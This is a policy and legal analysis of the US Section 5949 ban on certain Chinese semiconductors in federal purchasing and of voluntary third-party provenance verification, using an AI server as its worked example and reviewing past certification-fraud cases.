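# Voluntary third-party verification of chip provenance and legal presumptions of compliance

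## What is chip provenance, and why would a buyer want proof of it?

Chip provenance is the record of which companies designed, fabricated, packaged, tested and distributed a computer chip, and where they did it. The record matters in law because some governments forbid their agencies to buy electronics that contain chips from certain makers. Section 5949 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023, for example, will ban certain Chinese chips from federal purchases from 23 December 2027. Few sellers can trace every chip in their products. Under one proposal, a seller could choose to have an independent organisation check where its chips come from, and in return the law would presume that the seller has complied unless someone shows otherwise. Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends largely on how companies make and sell chips.

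### One server, and one chip inside it

As a running example, suppose a firm offers a US agency an AI server, a machine for training or running AI models. It contains accelerators (the processors that do most of the arithmetic), memory, storage, power regulators, network chips and a management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators monitor and restart the machine remotely. These chips come from many makers. The firm assembled the server, or perhaps only resells it, and made none of the chips.

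NVIDIA, which designs accelerators, says its previous-generation GB200 NVL72, a server the size of a full rack, has 1.2 million parts of every kind, not just chips (elsewhere it says "more than 600,000"). It says 200 partner companies build the system in more than 150 factories. For the current generation, Vera Rubin, NVIDIA counts hundreds of partners, more than 350 factories and 30 countries. The agency's server may be far smaller and still pose the same problem.

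For example, the Taiwanese company Aspeed supplies management controllers for servers with Nvidia chips, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. IMPO's company profile, *ASPEED Technology Inc*, describes Aspeed as "fabless", meaning it designs and sells chips but leaves their fabrication to others. So a buyer who knows that the controller is an Aspeed part still does not know which company fabricated it. The steps below follow the outline in the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*, with distribution added at the end.

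1. **Design.** Engineers decide what the chip must do, plan its circuits with specialised software and test the design before anyone builds it. They often license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other vendors, so even this stage can involve several companies.
2. **Wafer production.** A specialist producer grows a cylinder of very pure silicon, slices it into thin discs called wafers and polishes them.
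3. **Fabrication.** A foundry, a company that fabricates chips to other companies' designs, builds the circuits on the wafer. It deposits a layer of material, coats it with a light-sensitive film, exposes a pattern, etches away what the pattern leaves unprotected and implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts. Then it strips the film and starts again on the next layer.
4. **Packaging and testing.** A contractor cuts the wafer into individual chips, encases each one so that it can sit on a circuit board, and tests it for defects.
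5. **Distribution and assembly.** The finished controller goes to a distributor, or straight to a company that solders it onto a circuit board. A system builder installs the board in a server, and a reseller may stand between the builder and the agency.

*Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts chip production alone at four to six months and more than 500 stages. Some large manufacturers can do everything from design to packaging themselves, but they also contract out some of the work, so even a famous name on a chip does not prove who fabricated it.

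### Why the seller sees only one step back

People in the trade describe a supplier's distance from the final seller in tiers. The first tier sells directly to the final seller. In the example, the board maker might be the first tier, a distributor the second, Aspeed the third and the foundry the fourth. The final seller can ask the board maker questions because they have a contract, but it has no contract with the foundry and may never learn the foundry's name.

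In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent surveys to American companies about "mature-node" chips, the older and mostly cheaper kinds that go into almost everything electronic. According to BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, 44 per cent of the 97 companies that provided data and build chips into their products could not tell whether those products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries in China. Another 38 per cent knew that some did. Only 17 per cent could say that they sold products with none.

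The companies gave mundane reasons. Suppliers treat component details as proprietary and refuse to share them. Distributors and contract manufacturers buy the chips, so the company whose name is on the product is often not the buyer of record. Information about the foundry generally does not come with the purchase. Taking the product apart doesn't help much, because a chip often has no visible feature that shows who fabricated it. Virtually all the Chinese-fabricated chips in the survey came through American or European chip designers, so a policy of buying only from Western brands would have excluded almost none of them.

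The same companies estimated that Chinese-owned foundries made only about 2.8 per cent of the chips in their products, or 1.3 per cent by value. This estimate is shaky because three large respondents accounted for 80 per cent of the Chinese chips in it. But when a product has hundreds or thousands of chips, even a small share can mean that many products contain a Chinese chip. BIS concluded that about two thirds of the products, weighted by sales, contained or probably contained at least one chip from these foundries.

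In an AI server, overlooked parts such as power regulators probably need tracing more than the expensive accelerators do. Analogue chips, which include most power regulators, accounted for 58 per cent of what American chip suppliers had Chinese foundries make for them.

Even a customer as large as the US Department of Defense (DOD) has had trouble finding out where its parts come from. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the department's attempt to map the suppliers of the F-35 fighter. After about five years of work, officials had country-of-origin data on the first two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of some 40,000 parts. They estimated that they had covered less than 10 per cent of all the suppliers of components and raw materials behind those parts. Officials mainly blamed the contracts,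 which did not oblige suppliers to hand over the information. That leaves open the hopeful possibility that much of the information exists somewhere down the supply chain.

### Three questions that people confuse

The Section 5949 ban depends more on which company is behind a chip than on which country it comes from. On 17 February 2026, the FAR Council, the group of agencies that jointly write the rules for federal purchases, published draft text to carry out the ban. Under that draft, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), the ban covers chips "designed, produced, or provided by" three named Chinese companies, and the government can add others. A chip can therefore be banned because of its designer or supplier as well as its foundry. Samsung, Texas Instruments and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC all fabricate chips in China, but a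 factory's location alone does not put its chips under the ban.

A country-of-origin label is thus a poor substitute for provenance. The main federal procurement database lists the United States as the origin of nearly 100 per cent of the $1.3 billion of microcircuits that DOD bought in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Yet DOD estimates that 88 per cent of all microelectronics production and 98 per cent of packaging and testing happen overseas. The database entries are not necessarily false, because the two figures measure different things and over $400 million of those purchases came from vetted suppliers that use American foundries. But GAO explains that officials fill in these fields to show compliance with domestic-sourcing laws. The fields cover the finished product and the bulk of its content, and do not record where the components came from.

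*Is it genuine?* This question covers counterfeits and real chips that should never have reached the market. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* includes one such case, described by an engineer at Teradyne, a maker of test equipment. The engineer said customers of a former employer had returned faulty devices, which turned out to have failed inspection somewhere in the supply chain before somebody picked them up and sold them anyway. A reject like that may come from an acceptable foundry and so pass the ban, while an authentic, flawless chip from a banned foundry would fail it. The two questions overlap when someone has relabelled a chip, because the provenance record that goes with the label belongs to a different chip.

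*Where will it end up?* This question concerns the chip's future owners and users. It matters for export controls, which BIS uses to try to keep advanced AI chips out of Chinese military projects. Tracing every factory involved in making the accelerators in the example server would not show who will be running them in two years.

### Why governments care

The FAR Council's main stated reason is the risk of hidden functions. Someone involved in production could add a hardware backdoor (a concealed way into the chip) or malicious firmware (low-level software that runs on the chip), and both are much harder to find once the chip is inside a finished product. For example, someone who secretly commanded the management controller could interfere with the whole server. Provenance is only indirect evidence of tampering, because it shows who had the opportunity to tamper with a chip but not whether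 anyone did. A clean record also doesn't rule out sabotage by an employee of a trusted company.

Dependence on a rival is a separate concern, and it would remain even if every Chinese chip were harmless, because a foreign supplier can stop supplying. In 2024, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in military-grade electronics. In its report on mature-node chips, BIS expected China to account for almost half of all new manufacturing capacity for these chips over the following three to five years. American suppliers said that no other foundry was available for 31 per cent of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them. Rough statistics on the whole market would be enough to track this dependence, whereas searching for hidden functions requires information about the particular chip in a particular server.

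An inspector usually can't tell which foundry made a chip by looking at it, so an agency enforcing a ban has to rely on documents and on the people who vouch for them.

### Who does the vouching, and what it counts for in law

The simplest method is **self-certification**, in which the seller formally states that it complies and nobody outside checks. The FAR Council's proposed rule works this way. By submitting an offer, the firm with the AI server would certify that it had made a reasonable inquiry to find any banned chips, and that it would supply none except those it had disclosed or the government had waived.

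A **check by the customer** is one in which the company buying a part examines the supplier's evidence, for instance by asking for documents or sending its own auditors. But customers and suppliers are often also rivals. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, told the FAR Council in 2024 that a customer who learned who had designed a chip might poach the engineers and build a replacement.

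In a **check by an independent verifier**, an organisation that is neither buyer nor seller examines the evidence of a chip's provenance. If the evidence is sound, the verifier issues a credential, a dated statement that a named product or supplier met a published standard. The supplier can show the verifier records that it would keep from a customer. *Silicon Provenance* (2026), published by the chip manufacturing trade association SEMI, summarises a talk in which Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD argued for third-party review so that buyers need not rely on a company's own account of its chips. The FAR Council's draft says expressly that a reasonable inquiry need not include "independent third-party audits or other formal reviews".

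**Accreditation** is formal recognition that a verifier is competent and independent enough to issue credentials. Without it, a seller could simply choose the least strict verifier. DOD already accredits certain chip suppliers as trusted, and accrediting verifiers would extend the same idea.

A **safe harbour** is a provision that shields a party from specific liabilities if it meets stated conditions. The proposed rule has one for contractors who discover a banned chip after winning a contract. If another company made the product and the contractor reports the chip within 72 hours, the contractor would not face civil liability on the basis of that report.

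A **rebuttable presumption** is a rule under which a court or agency treats one fact as true once someone proves another, unless evidence shows otherwise. An American law against forced labour uses one against importers. According to SIA, customs officers presume that goods with any input from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour. The proposed presumption for chips would instead favour the seller. If the seller proved that it held a valid credential for a server, the agency would presume that the server contained no banned chips.

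A presumption of compliance and a safe harbour protect the firm differently. Suppose its server has a credential, but an invoice later proves that one of the power regulators came from a banned foundry. That evidence would rebut a presumption of compliance, and the firm would be held responsible for the chip like any other firm. A safe harbour whose only condition was the credential would still protect it.

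## What does the US ban on certain Chinese chips ask of contractors?

Congress enacted Section 5949 on 23 December 2022 and gave agencies and their suppliers five years to prepare. The statute forbids agency heads to make certain purchases. Contractors' duties come from regulations that the statute orders the FAR Council to write, and it lists what those regulations must contain. The Council's proposed rule of February 2026 departs from the statute in several places that affect whether an outside check would be worth paying for.

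### Which chips, and in which products

The statute bans what it calls a "covered semiconductor product or service", or covered chip for short. The term includes chips from three Chinese companies, the foundry SMIC and the memory chip makers CXMT and YMTC, and from their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. It also includes products that contain these chips and services that use them, so a circuit board with a single SMIC power regulator is itself a covered item.

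The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce can add other companies, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the FBI. The company must be owned by, controlled by "or otherwise connected to" the government of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country that Commerce designates, and "connected to" is loose enough to include many firms. The decision takes effect through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so a chip with an acceptable record could become a covered chip from one day to the next without any change in its supply chain. Under the proposed rule, the ban doesn't apply to a newly designated company's chips in contracts already under way unless someone modifies the contract to include them.

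The ban has two prohibitions. The main one bars agencies from buying electronic products or services that include covered chips. No agency could buy the AI server from the running example if one of its power regulators came from SMIC.

The wider prohibition applies only to critical systems, and it also covers products that use other products containing covered chips. The FAR Council gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. If the drone contains a covered chip, an agency could not buy the station for a critical system, even if the station itself contains none. By the same logic, an intelligence agency might be unable to buy an AI server with no covered chips to run a separate storage cabinet that contains YMTC memory.

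Critical systems include those for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and weapons, and any others identified by DOD or the interagency Federal Acquisition Security Council. Payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems don't count. The contracting officer, who runs the purchase, must state in the call for bids which requirements involve critical systems.

Section 889, an earlier ban on certain telecommunications equipment, covers equipment that contractors use themselves. National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* (2026) describes early uncertainty over whether Section 5949 would do the same. The proposed rule forbids contractors to *provide* covered chips to the government, which leaves out the laptops in a contractor's own offices. But it treats any service that uses electronic products as an electronic service, so a cloud company that rents computing time to an agency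 seems to need servers without covered chips, even though the agency never receives the servers.

The ban applies to purchases at any price, including ordinary off-the-shelf goods. It does not cover most commercial services, other than information technology and telecommunications. The FAR Council gives the example of hotel accommodation, where it sees little risk to the government and the government is a small customer.

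### Exceptions and waivers

Agencies don't have to remove covered chips from equipment they already have on 23 December 2027. They can also keep that equipment running for the rest of its life, which under the proposed rule includes using spare parts, replacement components and support services. The statute seems to protect only the chips already inside the equipment, so the FAR Council probably added the allowance for new spare parts itself.

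A temporary exception, which ends on 23 December 2028, covers commercial products and services for which "there are no alternative sources available". The FAR Council added it after companies asked for more time, and partly to save agencies from processing many waivers. The Council didn't explain how hard anyone must look for an alternative. The government, not the seller, decides whether the exception applies, based on what the seller discloses.

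An agency head can waive the ban for up to two years at a time, and can renew the waiver. To do so, the agency head must consult Commerce and find that no compliant product is available when needed at US market prices, or at a price that is not prohibitively high. The agency head must also consult the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence and find that the waiver could not reasonably be expected to compromise critical national security interests.

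The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can each grant waivers for any agency when critical national security interests require it. The Secretaries of Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy can do the same after consulting one of those two. Whoever grants a waiver must send Congress a justification within 30 days.

The FAR Council describes exceptions and waivers as "a bridge to near-term compliance", so relying on waivers in the long term is risky for contractors. The council expects agencies' spending on considering waivers to fall from about $2.7 million in the first year to about $55,000 a year from the fourth year onwards.

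### Before the bid

The statute makes contractors responsible for "detecting and avoiding" covered chips. The FAR Council added the phrase "reasonable inquiry" (Inside Government Contracts, *Chips on the Table*, 2024). The proposed rule defines it as an inquiry "intended to uncover any information in the entity's possession", including information from outside sources. A firm might search manufacturers' websites or use commercial software that maps supply chains. The FAR Council expects most firms to review all their products once rather than for every bid.

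If the firm still doesn't know where the chips came from, it must require its suppliers at the next tier down to make their own inquiry and certify the result. In the example, the server firm asks the board maker who fabricated the management controller. The board maker doesn't know, so it asks the distributor, and the distributor asks Aspeed, which knows. Aspeed certifies the answer to the distributor, and each firm up the chain certifies it in turn, possibly without seeing any evidence beyond the signature of the firm below it.

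The proposed rule lets each of them stop there. A firm acting in good faith may rely on a supplier's certificate unless it finds discrepancies or "has reason to doubt the accuracy of the certification". Both this allowance and the exemption from independent audits come from the statute itself. The FAR Council therefore could not make outside audits of these certificates compulsory unless Congress changed the law, but a voluntary scheme would not need that change.

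These terms discourage outside verification, and a contractor concerned only with legal exposure could reasonably decide against it. A supplier's signature satisfies the inquiry requirement at almost no cost, while a verifier charges a fee and might find a discrepancy that ends the contractor's right to rely on the signature.

The counterargument is that the meaning of "reason to doubt" is unclear. For example, must a contractor investigate if the board maker returns a certificate for several hundred chips an hour after the request, or if a newspaper reports that one of the board maker's chip suppliers has moved production to SMIC? The proposed rule contains no examples and no test, and a contractor who guesses wrong will find out years later, from someone judging in hindsight. A credential from a competent verifier would be useful evidence that the contractor's reliance was reasonable at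 the time.

Contractors may soon have an even easier option. Commerce is considering a website that lists organisations which have certified that their electronic products and services contain no covered chips. Contractors could rely on the list without further inquiry, subject to the same limits about discrepancies and doubt. If the board maker were listed, the server firm could simply look it up.

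The list would spare a popular supplier from answering the same question repeatedly, but it would consist of self-certifications on a government website. The proposed rule describes no check by Commerce before an organisation is listed and no schedule for renewing entries. Entries would also cover whole organisations, not individual products. On a literal reading, a company that sells one toy with an SMIC chip could not honestly sign up, even if its servers contain no banned chips. In its explanation, the FAR Council says only that Commerce is "considering" the list, while the draft contract text refers to it as though it will exist and leaves a blank for the web address. Commerce will host a separate list of the companies that it or DOD has added to the ban, which the FAR Council treats as settled.

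When the firm then bids, it certifies both that it made a reasonable inquiry and that its product contains no covered chips. Suppose the server firm does everything the inquiry clause requires, but the board maker gives it a false certificate and it delivers a server with an SMIC power regulator, which is a covered chip. The certification that there are no covered chips has no qualifier such as "to the best of its knowledge", and the proposed rule has no provision excusing the mistake if the inquiry was reasonable. The reliance clause settles how far a firm has to look, but not who is responsible for a wrong result.

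A firm that finds a covered chip must disclose it with the offer. It gives the product's brand and model, and as much as it knows about who produced the chip and which facilities designed, fabricated, packaged and tested it. It also explains what the chip does, how the chip's function affects the risk and whether a compliant alternative exists. Agency staff then decide whether an exception applies, whether to seek a waiver or whether to give the contract to another firm. This gives firms a reason not to check closely, since a careful firm may lose the contract to a rival whose product contains the same chip but whose supplier has certified that it doesn't.

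### After the contract

The duty to look out for covered chips continues after the firm wins the contract. If it finds one it has not disclosed, is told of one by any source or has reason to suspect one, it must report this to the contracting officer in writing within 72 hours, even if it believes an exception covers the chip.

The statute is much less strict, requiring notice within 60 days and only for critical systems. The FAR Council reads 60 days as a maximum, which it believes left it free to set a shorter deadline. It also extended the duty to every electronic product and service under the contract. It pointed to similar deadlines elsewhere: one business day under the rules for Section 889, three business days under the ban on software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and 72 hours for reporting cyber incidents to DOD.

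The 72-hour deadline is manageable when an engineer has found a chip with SMIC's name in its paperwork, but much harder when the firm has only a suspicion. The server firm might need weeks to get an answer from Aspeed through two intermediaries. The clause allows it to report just "as much information as known", so cautious firms will probably report many suspicions they haven't confirmed.

The statute requires regulations that make contractors who supply electronic products responsible for any rework needed to remedy the use of a covered chip, and that bar them from charging this work to the government as an allowable (reimbursable) cost. The proposed clause would make a contractor responsible for rework only if it fails to report and is also a "semiconductor covered entity", a company that designs chips using American technology and buys from SMIC or from a company added later. A reseller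 or server builder usually isn't one. The FAR Council doesn't explain why the clause is narrower than the statute. An agency could presumably still use its ordinary contract rights against a builder that delivered a forbidden product, but the final rule should settle this.

Chip designers in that category must also tell customers outside the federal government when products sold to them contain covered chips. The FAR Council does not prescribe a method, but suggests that a notice on a website or in a sales agreement might be enough.

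### What the existing safe harbour protects

The proposed rule's safe harbour for firms that report covered chips has two branches.

Only the branch for goods made by others shields a contractor who reports in time from civil liability "on the basis of such notification". The government also can't use the notification to find that the contractor is not "presently responsible", a finding that can shut a firm out of federal contracts.

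Contractors get the same protection for **goods they made or assembled** only if they also make a "comprehensive and documentable effort to identify and remove" the covered chips. The proposed rule doesn't define this effort.

What the firm with the AI server must do depends largely on whether it assembled the server itself. If it bought the server complete and resold it, prompt notice is enough. If it assembled the server from other companies' boards, it also needs the documented effort, although it may know no more about the power regulator than a reseller would. A verifier's file on the server's chips could help show that effort. Matching protections apply to covered chips that a firm discloses with its offer, before the government awards a contract.

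These protections cover the act of notifying. Suppose the server firm certified in January that it would supply no covered chips, found an SMIC part in June and reported it the next day. The report can't be held against the firm, but neither the statute nor the FAR Council's explanation settles whether the government can still sue over the January certificate, using the board maker's invoices as evidence. A narrow reading would allow the suit because the claim rests on the certificate, not the notification. A broad reading would bar it, since a promise of immunity would be nearly worthless if the report led investigators straight to a different claim about the same chip. The narrow reading is closer to the statute's wording, but the broad one better fits Congress's evident wish to have firms come forward.

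The safe harbour has other gaps. A firm that reports on the fifth day has missed the deadline and loses the protection. A firm is also unprotected if a competitor or former employee reports the chip first and the firm itself stays silent. The protection covers only civil liability. It is also unclear whether the FAR Council has the authority to offer all of it. Congress provided immunity for notices about critical systems, but the proposed rule extends it to notices about any electronic product. A court might doubt that a regulation can shield a firm from another federal statute, such as the False Claims Act, where Congress did not provide for it.

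The FAR Council acknowledges that Section 5949 contains no civil or criminal penalties, but it relies on the "potential consequences" of non-compliance to deter cheating. Those consequences must come from general law, which creates the firm's main legal risk and is where the present safe harbour is least clear.

### Why the government dropped parts lists

The FAR Council considered making contractors submit documents that prove compliance, such as a hardware bill of materials (a list of a product's components). It decided against this "at this time" because of the likely cost and how widely the electronics industry currently uses such lists. It left open the possibility of adding a requirement later if more of the industry adopts them.

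Two years earlier, the FAR Council had considered a more ambitious scheme, in which sellers would identify the companies and facilities behind the chips in every electronic product. It asked for comments on the scheme in an advance notice, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2024). Some of the eighteen respondents argued that the electronics supply chain was too complex for this kind of regulation. Respondents also urged the Council to limit costs and protect proprietary information.

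| | Section 5949 | 2024 notice | 2026 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a covered chip | Up to 60 days | 60 days | 72 hours |
| What the reports cover | Critical systems | Critical systems | Any electronic product or service under the contract |
| Provenance details from sellers | No requirement | Considered for every electronic product | Only for covered chips that the seller reports |
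| Certificates from suppliers in countries of concern | No special rule | Extra checks required | No special rule |
| Commerce's public list | No mention | Products that contain covered chips | Organisations that certify they supply none, and companies added to the ban |
| Commercial services | No mention | Included | Only information technology and telecommunications |

The forms for reporting covered chips, in the third row, still include the details that the FAR Council once considered collecting for everything, down to the facility that packaged the chip. Oddly, the government would thus receive the fullest provenance records for chips it already knows are banned, and only a signature for the rest.

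In 2024 the FAR Council planned to require contractors to look more closely at suppliers established or operating in countries of concern, even when those suppliers had certified compliance. The proposed rule omits that requirement (fourth row), so a contractor may rely on a certificate from a circuit-board factory in Shenzhen on the same terms as one from a factory in Texas.

Another part of Section 5949 went further, ordering Commerce to set up a traceability initiative by December 2024 and to develop a process for tracking chips "from design to disposal" across federal purchasing. The proposed rule doesn't carry out that part.

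### What the government thinks this will cost

The FAR Council estimates the total cost at $1.859 billion over ten years, before discounting. Contractors and suppliers would bear nearly all of it, and the government's share is about $61 million. The first year is the most expensive, at $530 million.

The FAR Council estimates that the inquiries would cost 45,900 prime contractors (those who deal with the government directly) an average of $1,118.25 each in the first year and $745.50 a year after that. They would cost another 229,500 suppliers $380 each, bringing the first-year total to about $139 million. Reading the rule would cost more, about $194 million, because the Council allows four hours for each of the 550,000 firms registered to do business with the government.

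The paperwork estimates imply about 12 hours of work for each prime contractor and four for each supplier. Twelve hours may be plenty for a firm that sells one kind of label printer, but it looks far too low for a firm that sells AI servers, given DOD's long struggle to trace the F-35's suppliers. The FAR Council concedes that the effort "may vary substantially", and the average includes many small firms with simple products. Even so, the figure makes sense only if most firms collect certificates and do no further checking.

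The number of suppliers is also a guess. The FAR Council had no data, so it assumed five for every prime contractor.

The FAR Council's estimate of how many covered chips will turn up also seems low. It expects 2,295 firms, or 5 per cent of the prime contractors making inquiries, to disclose covered chips in the first year. BIS's estimate is far higher, at two thirds of products, but the figures are not directly comparable because BIS counts chips from every Chinese-owned foundry in China, not just the companies in Section 5949. Still, the 2024 notice assumed that 10 to 20 per cent of the chips in affected products would be non-compliant, and the FAR Council does not explain the change.

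If the 5 per cent estimate is too low, so is the estimated cost of fixing products. The FAR Council assumes that switching to a different product costs a firm $50,000 on average and that redesigning its own costs $325,000. It expects only 115 firms to face a redesign in the first year. Switches and redesigns together would cost about $152 million that year. Each additional firm with a covered chip in its own design would add a redesign cost several hundred times the cost of its inquiry.

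### Where the rule stands in December 2026

Section 5949 gave the FAR Council until 23 December 2025 to issue its regulations. The council missed the deadline and published a proposed rule eight weeks later. Comments closed on 20 April 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026), called the proposal the "second and penultimate step", with the final rule still to come. The council appears not to have issued the final rule by early December 2026, little more than a year before the ban starts.

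Further delay to the regulations would not move the ban's starting date, because the statute binds agency heads directly. But the certifications, the 72-hour notices and the safe harbour all depend on the regulations, as does much of the ban's scope. According to the FAR Council, the statute doesn't apply to commercial products, off-the-shelf goods or smaller purchases until officials formally determine that it should, and so far they have only announced that they intend to do so. Without those determinations, the ban might not cover the AI server at all, because it is a commercial product.

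The FAR is being revised while the chip rule is still a proposal. On 23 June 2026 the FAR Council proposed revisions to twenty parts of the FAR, which Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes as a move to replace temporary changes with permanent regulations. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026) reports that one of the proposals would reorganise Part 40, which contains the security and supply chain rules, into three subparts. The chip rule would also go into Part 40, and its draft clauses still have placeholder numbers, so they will at least need to be renumbered.

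Substantive changes are also possible. The overhaul reduces the number of certifications that contractors must make under another part of the FAR, and a new chip certification would go against that trend. But Section 5949 expressly requires this one, so the FAR Council can't drop it to simplify the rules. The Council has more freedom to change the 72-hour deadline, the Commerce list and the details of a reasonable inquiry.

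Congress could change any of this in one of its annual defence acts. As of June 2026, the text of the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks in the procurement*, which carries Section 5949 as a note, showed no amendment to the ban. The same publisher's copy of another chapter of the Code already included the defence act of December 2025, so that act probably did not change the chip ban. It added a similar ban on buying from certain biotechnology companies.

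## Why add outside verifiers, and who has proposed it?

The usual argument for outside verifiers is that sellers' own certificates have already failed once. The Box Commons, which is writing standards for verifying AI hardware, makes this argument in its *Comment on FAR Semiconductor Prohibition (Case 2023-008)* (2026). Its example is Section 889, the earlier ban on telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. The organisation believes contractors certified compliance "in good faith" but couldn't see far enough into their supply chains to know whether they were right. It mentions audits and investigations but names no particular case.

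A seller may sign a false certificate because it is lying, because it didn't bother to check, or because it acted in good faith but had no way to find out the truth. A voluntary verifier mainly helps sellers in the last group. It does little about sellers who lie, because they won't hire one.

### What auditors found under the Huawei ban

The General Services Administration (GSA) Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (2023) is the audit that best fits the complaint. GSA runs a large online catalogue from which federal agencies buy commercial goods. Between November 2018 and February 2022, GSA ran nine rounds of automated keyword searches for banned products. The searches flagged 2,787 items, and GSA's specialists concluded that 32 of them, offered under 23 contracts, were banned. In all 23 cases, the contractor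 had certified that it neither provided nor used banned equipment.

The apparent failure rate of 100 per cent can't be applied to the whole catalogue, because GSA had found those contracts by looking for banned items. The auditors also checked the price lists of 34 contracts and found banned items on four, but this sample wasn't random either. It consisted of the 23 known offenders and 11 contracts that the auditors had picked because they looked suspicious. The totals also include antivirus software covered by a separate ban on the Russian company Kaspersky, so a firm that sold only that software may have signed a true Section 889 certificate.

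The mistakes were often easy to spot. The auditors found two further listings that GSA had missed in its searches, although the product descriptions named Dahua and ZTE, two of the banned companies. GSA later said that only one of the two products was banned. One contractor uploaded the same banned item several times over about a year, after GSA had caught it. Ten of the 32 items reappeared under slightly different part numbers, and GSA couldn't tell whether anyone had changed the numbers on purpose.

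None of this fits The Box Commons' diagnosis very well, because a reseller can notice the name Dahua in its own catalogue entry without seeing deep into its supply chain. The audit is better evidence of carelessness and of what happens when nobody checks a certificate. The buyer found many of the errors with a keyword search, but that wouldn't work for most chips, because a catalogue entry for a server doesn't name the foundry that made its power regulators.

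GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the same ban. GAO asked six departments with intelligence arms to search their computer networks for equipment from the five named companies. Four departments found none, the Department of Energy found one possible device, and DOD found three. In 2019, DOD had counted more than 300 networked video devices from these companies. The two DOD figures aren't directly comparable, since the recent scan covered only the perimeter of its network, but they give little reason to think that large amounts of Huawei and Hikvision equipment have been entering under false certificates.

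The searches could have missed equipment, though, because GAO didn't ask the departments to look for the companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, of which GSA's auditors counted more than 400. A network scan also identifies a device's maker but not the makers of its components. Department of Homeland Security officials told GAO that manufacturers were reluctant to share supply chain information, so the department couldn't always tell whether its devices contained components from affiliates of the banned companies. This is the more relevant finding for Section 5949, which is about components.

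### Sellers who lied

The Treasury Department learned that its buildings contained banned cameras only because of a criminal investigation into the seller. GAO identifies the seller as Aventura Technologies, a New York company that pleaded guilty in March 2024. According to the IRS's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation* (2024), the company passed off Chinese-made security equipment as American for more than a decade. It took in over $112 million, including more than $20 million from federal contracts.

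Aventura's chief executive had a Chinese manufacturer remove its own initials from the circuit boards, and staff showed visitors a fake laboratory. Customs officers intercepted a shipment from China, secretly marked a night-vision camera and let it continue. Two weeks later the camera arrived at a Navy submarine base in Connecticut.

Most of this happened before Section 889 took effect in August 2019, so the lies were mainly about country of origin. The same is true of 2M Solutions, a Texas company whose owner was sentenced to four years in prison. *Texas Man Who Lied About Origin of Chinese-Made Products Sentenced* (2023), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas, describes how 2M swapped the labels on Chinese products and repeatedly certified that the products complied with the Buy American law.

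In a New Jersey case, prosecutors charged the head of a camera company in January 2024 with falsely telling police forces and prosecutors' offices that its cameras complied with Section 889, Inside Government Contracts reported. State and local customers had bought $35 million of the company's equipment, about $15 million of it with federal money. The complaint alleges that the company asked its supplier to leave the branding off. Inside Government Contracts identifies the manufacturer as Hikvision, while 404 Media's *New Jersey Used COVID Relief Funds* identifies it as Dahua. Both manufacturers are on the Section 889 list.

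These cases show that a determined seller will sign false statements, but they are weak evidence for a *voluntary* scheme. Aventura would never have volunteered, and if a customer had insisted, the fake laboratory might have fooled a verifier on an announced visit, as it fooled others. Proving the fraud took investigators who could open other people's shipments. Credentials would put pressure on such a firm only if they became so common that buyers grew suspicious of sellers without one.

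### Firms that don't know

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) survey on older, mature-node chips suggests that many companies honestly don't know where their chips were made. *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024) reports that 44 per cent of the companies that build chips into products couldn't tell whether they were using any from Chinese foundries. BIS collected the answers under the Defense Production Act. The 97 companies were large buyers, with combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion and more than a sixth of the world's chip purchases by value.

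BIS found that companies could identify the foundry for only 23 per cent of the defence products they knew or expected to contain chips from Chinese foundries. This is a serious gap because Section 5949's list of banned companies includes SMIC but not Hua Hong, another big Chinese foundry group. Together the two made 78 per cent of the chips that American suppliers ordered from Chinese foundries. A server firm that knows only that a chip came from a Chinese foundry still doesn't know whether it can sell the server.

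The Box Commons rightly points out that many firms that will have to certify under Section 5949 don't have the facts they need, so even an honest signature from them provides little assurance.

However, the 22 chip suppliers that BIS questioned in the same survey could report which foundries they used, why they had chosen them and often what they paid. Since chip suppliers generally know who fabricates their chips, a chain of truthful certificates could in principle pass that knowledge up to the server firm without an outside check. A verifier is worth paying for when some company in the chain won't tell a customer where the chips were made, signs a certificate without asking its own supplier, or lies.

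### What counterfeit parts add

Official investigations of counterfeit military parts show how a supplier's lie about a part can be passed up the supply chain by firms that may not know about it. In 2012 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported that its inquiry into DOD's suppliers had found 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts, according to AINonline's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). The committee's staff followed 100 of the cases back through the supply chain and traced 70 per cent of the suspect parts to China.

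Hong Dark Electronic Trade, a supplier in Shenzhen, had put about 84,000 suspect parts into the military supply chain, and some reached aircraft collision-warning systems. The committee blamed DOD and its contractors for failing to detect, test or report counterfeit parts. The Chinese government refused visas to the committee's staff, and a private verifier that wants to inspect a Chinese factory may not get better access.

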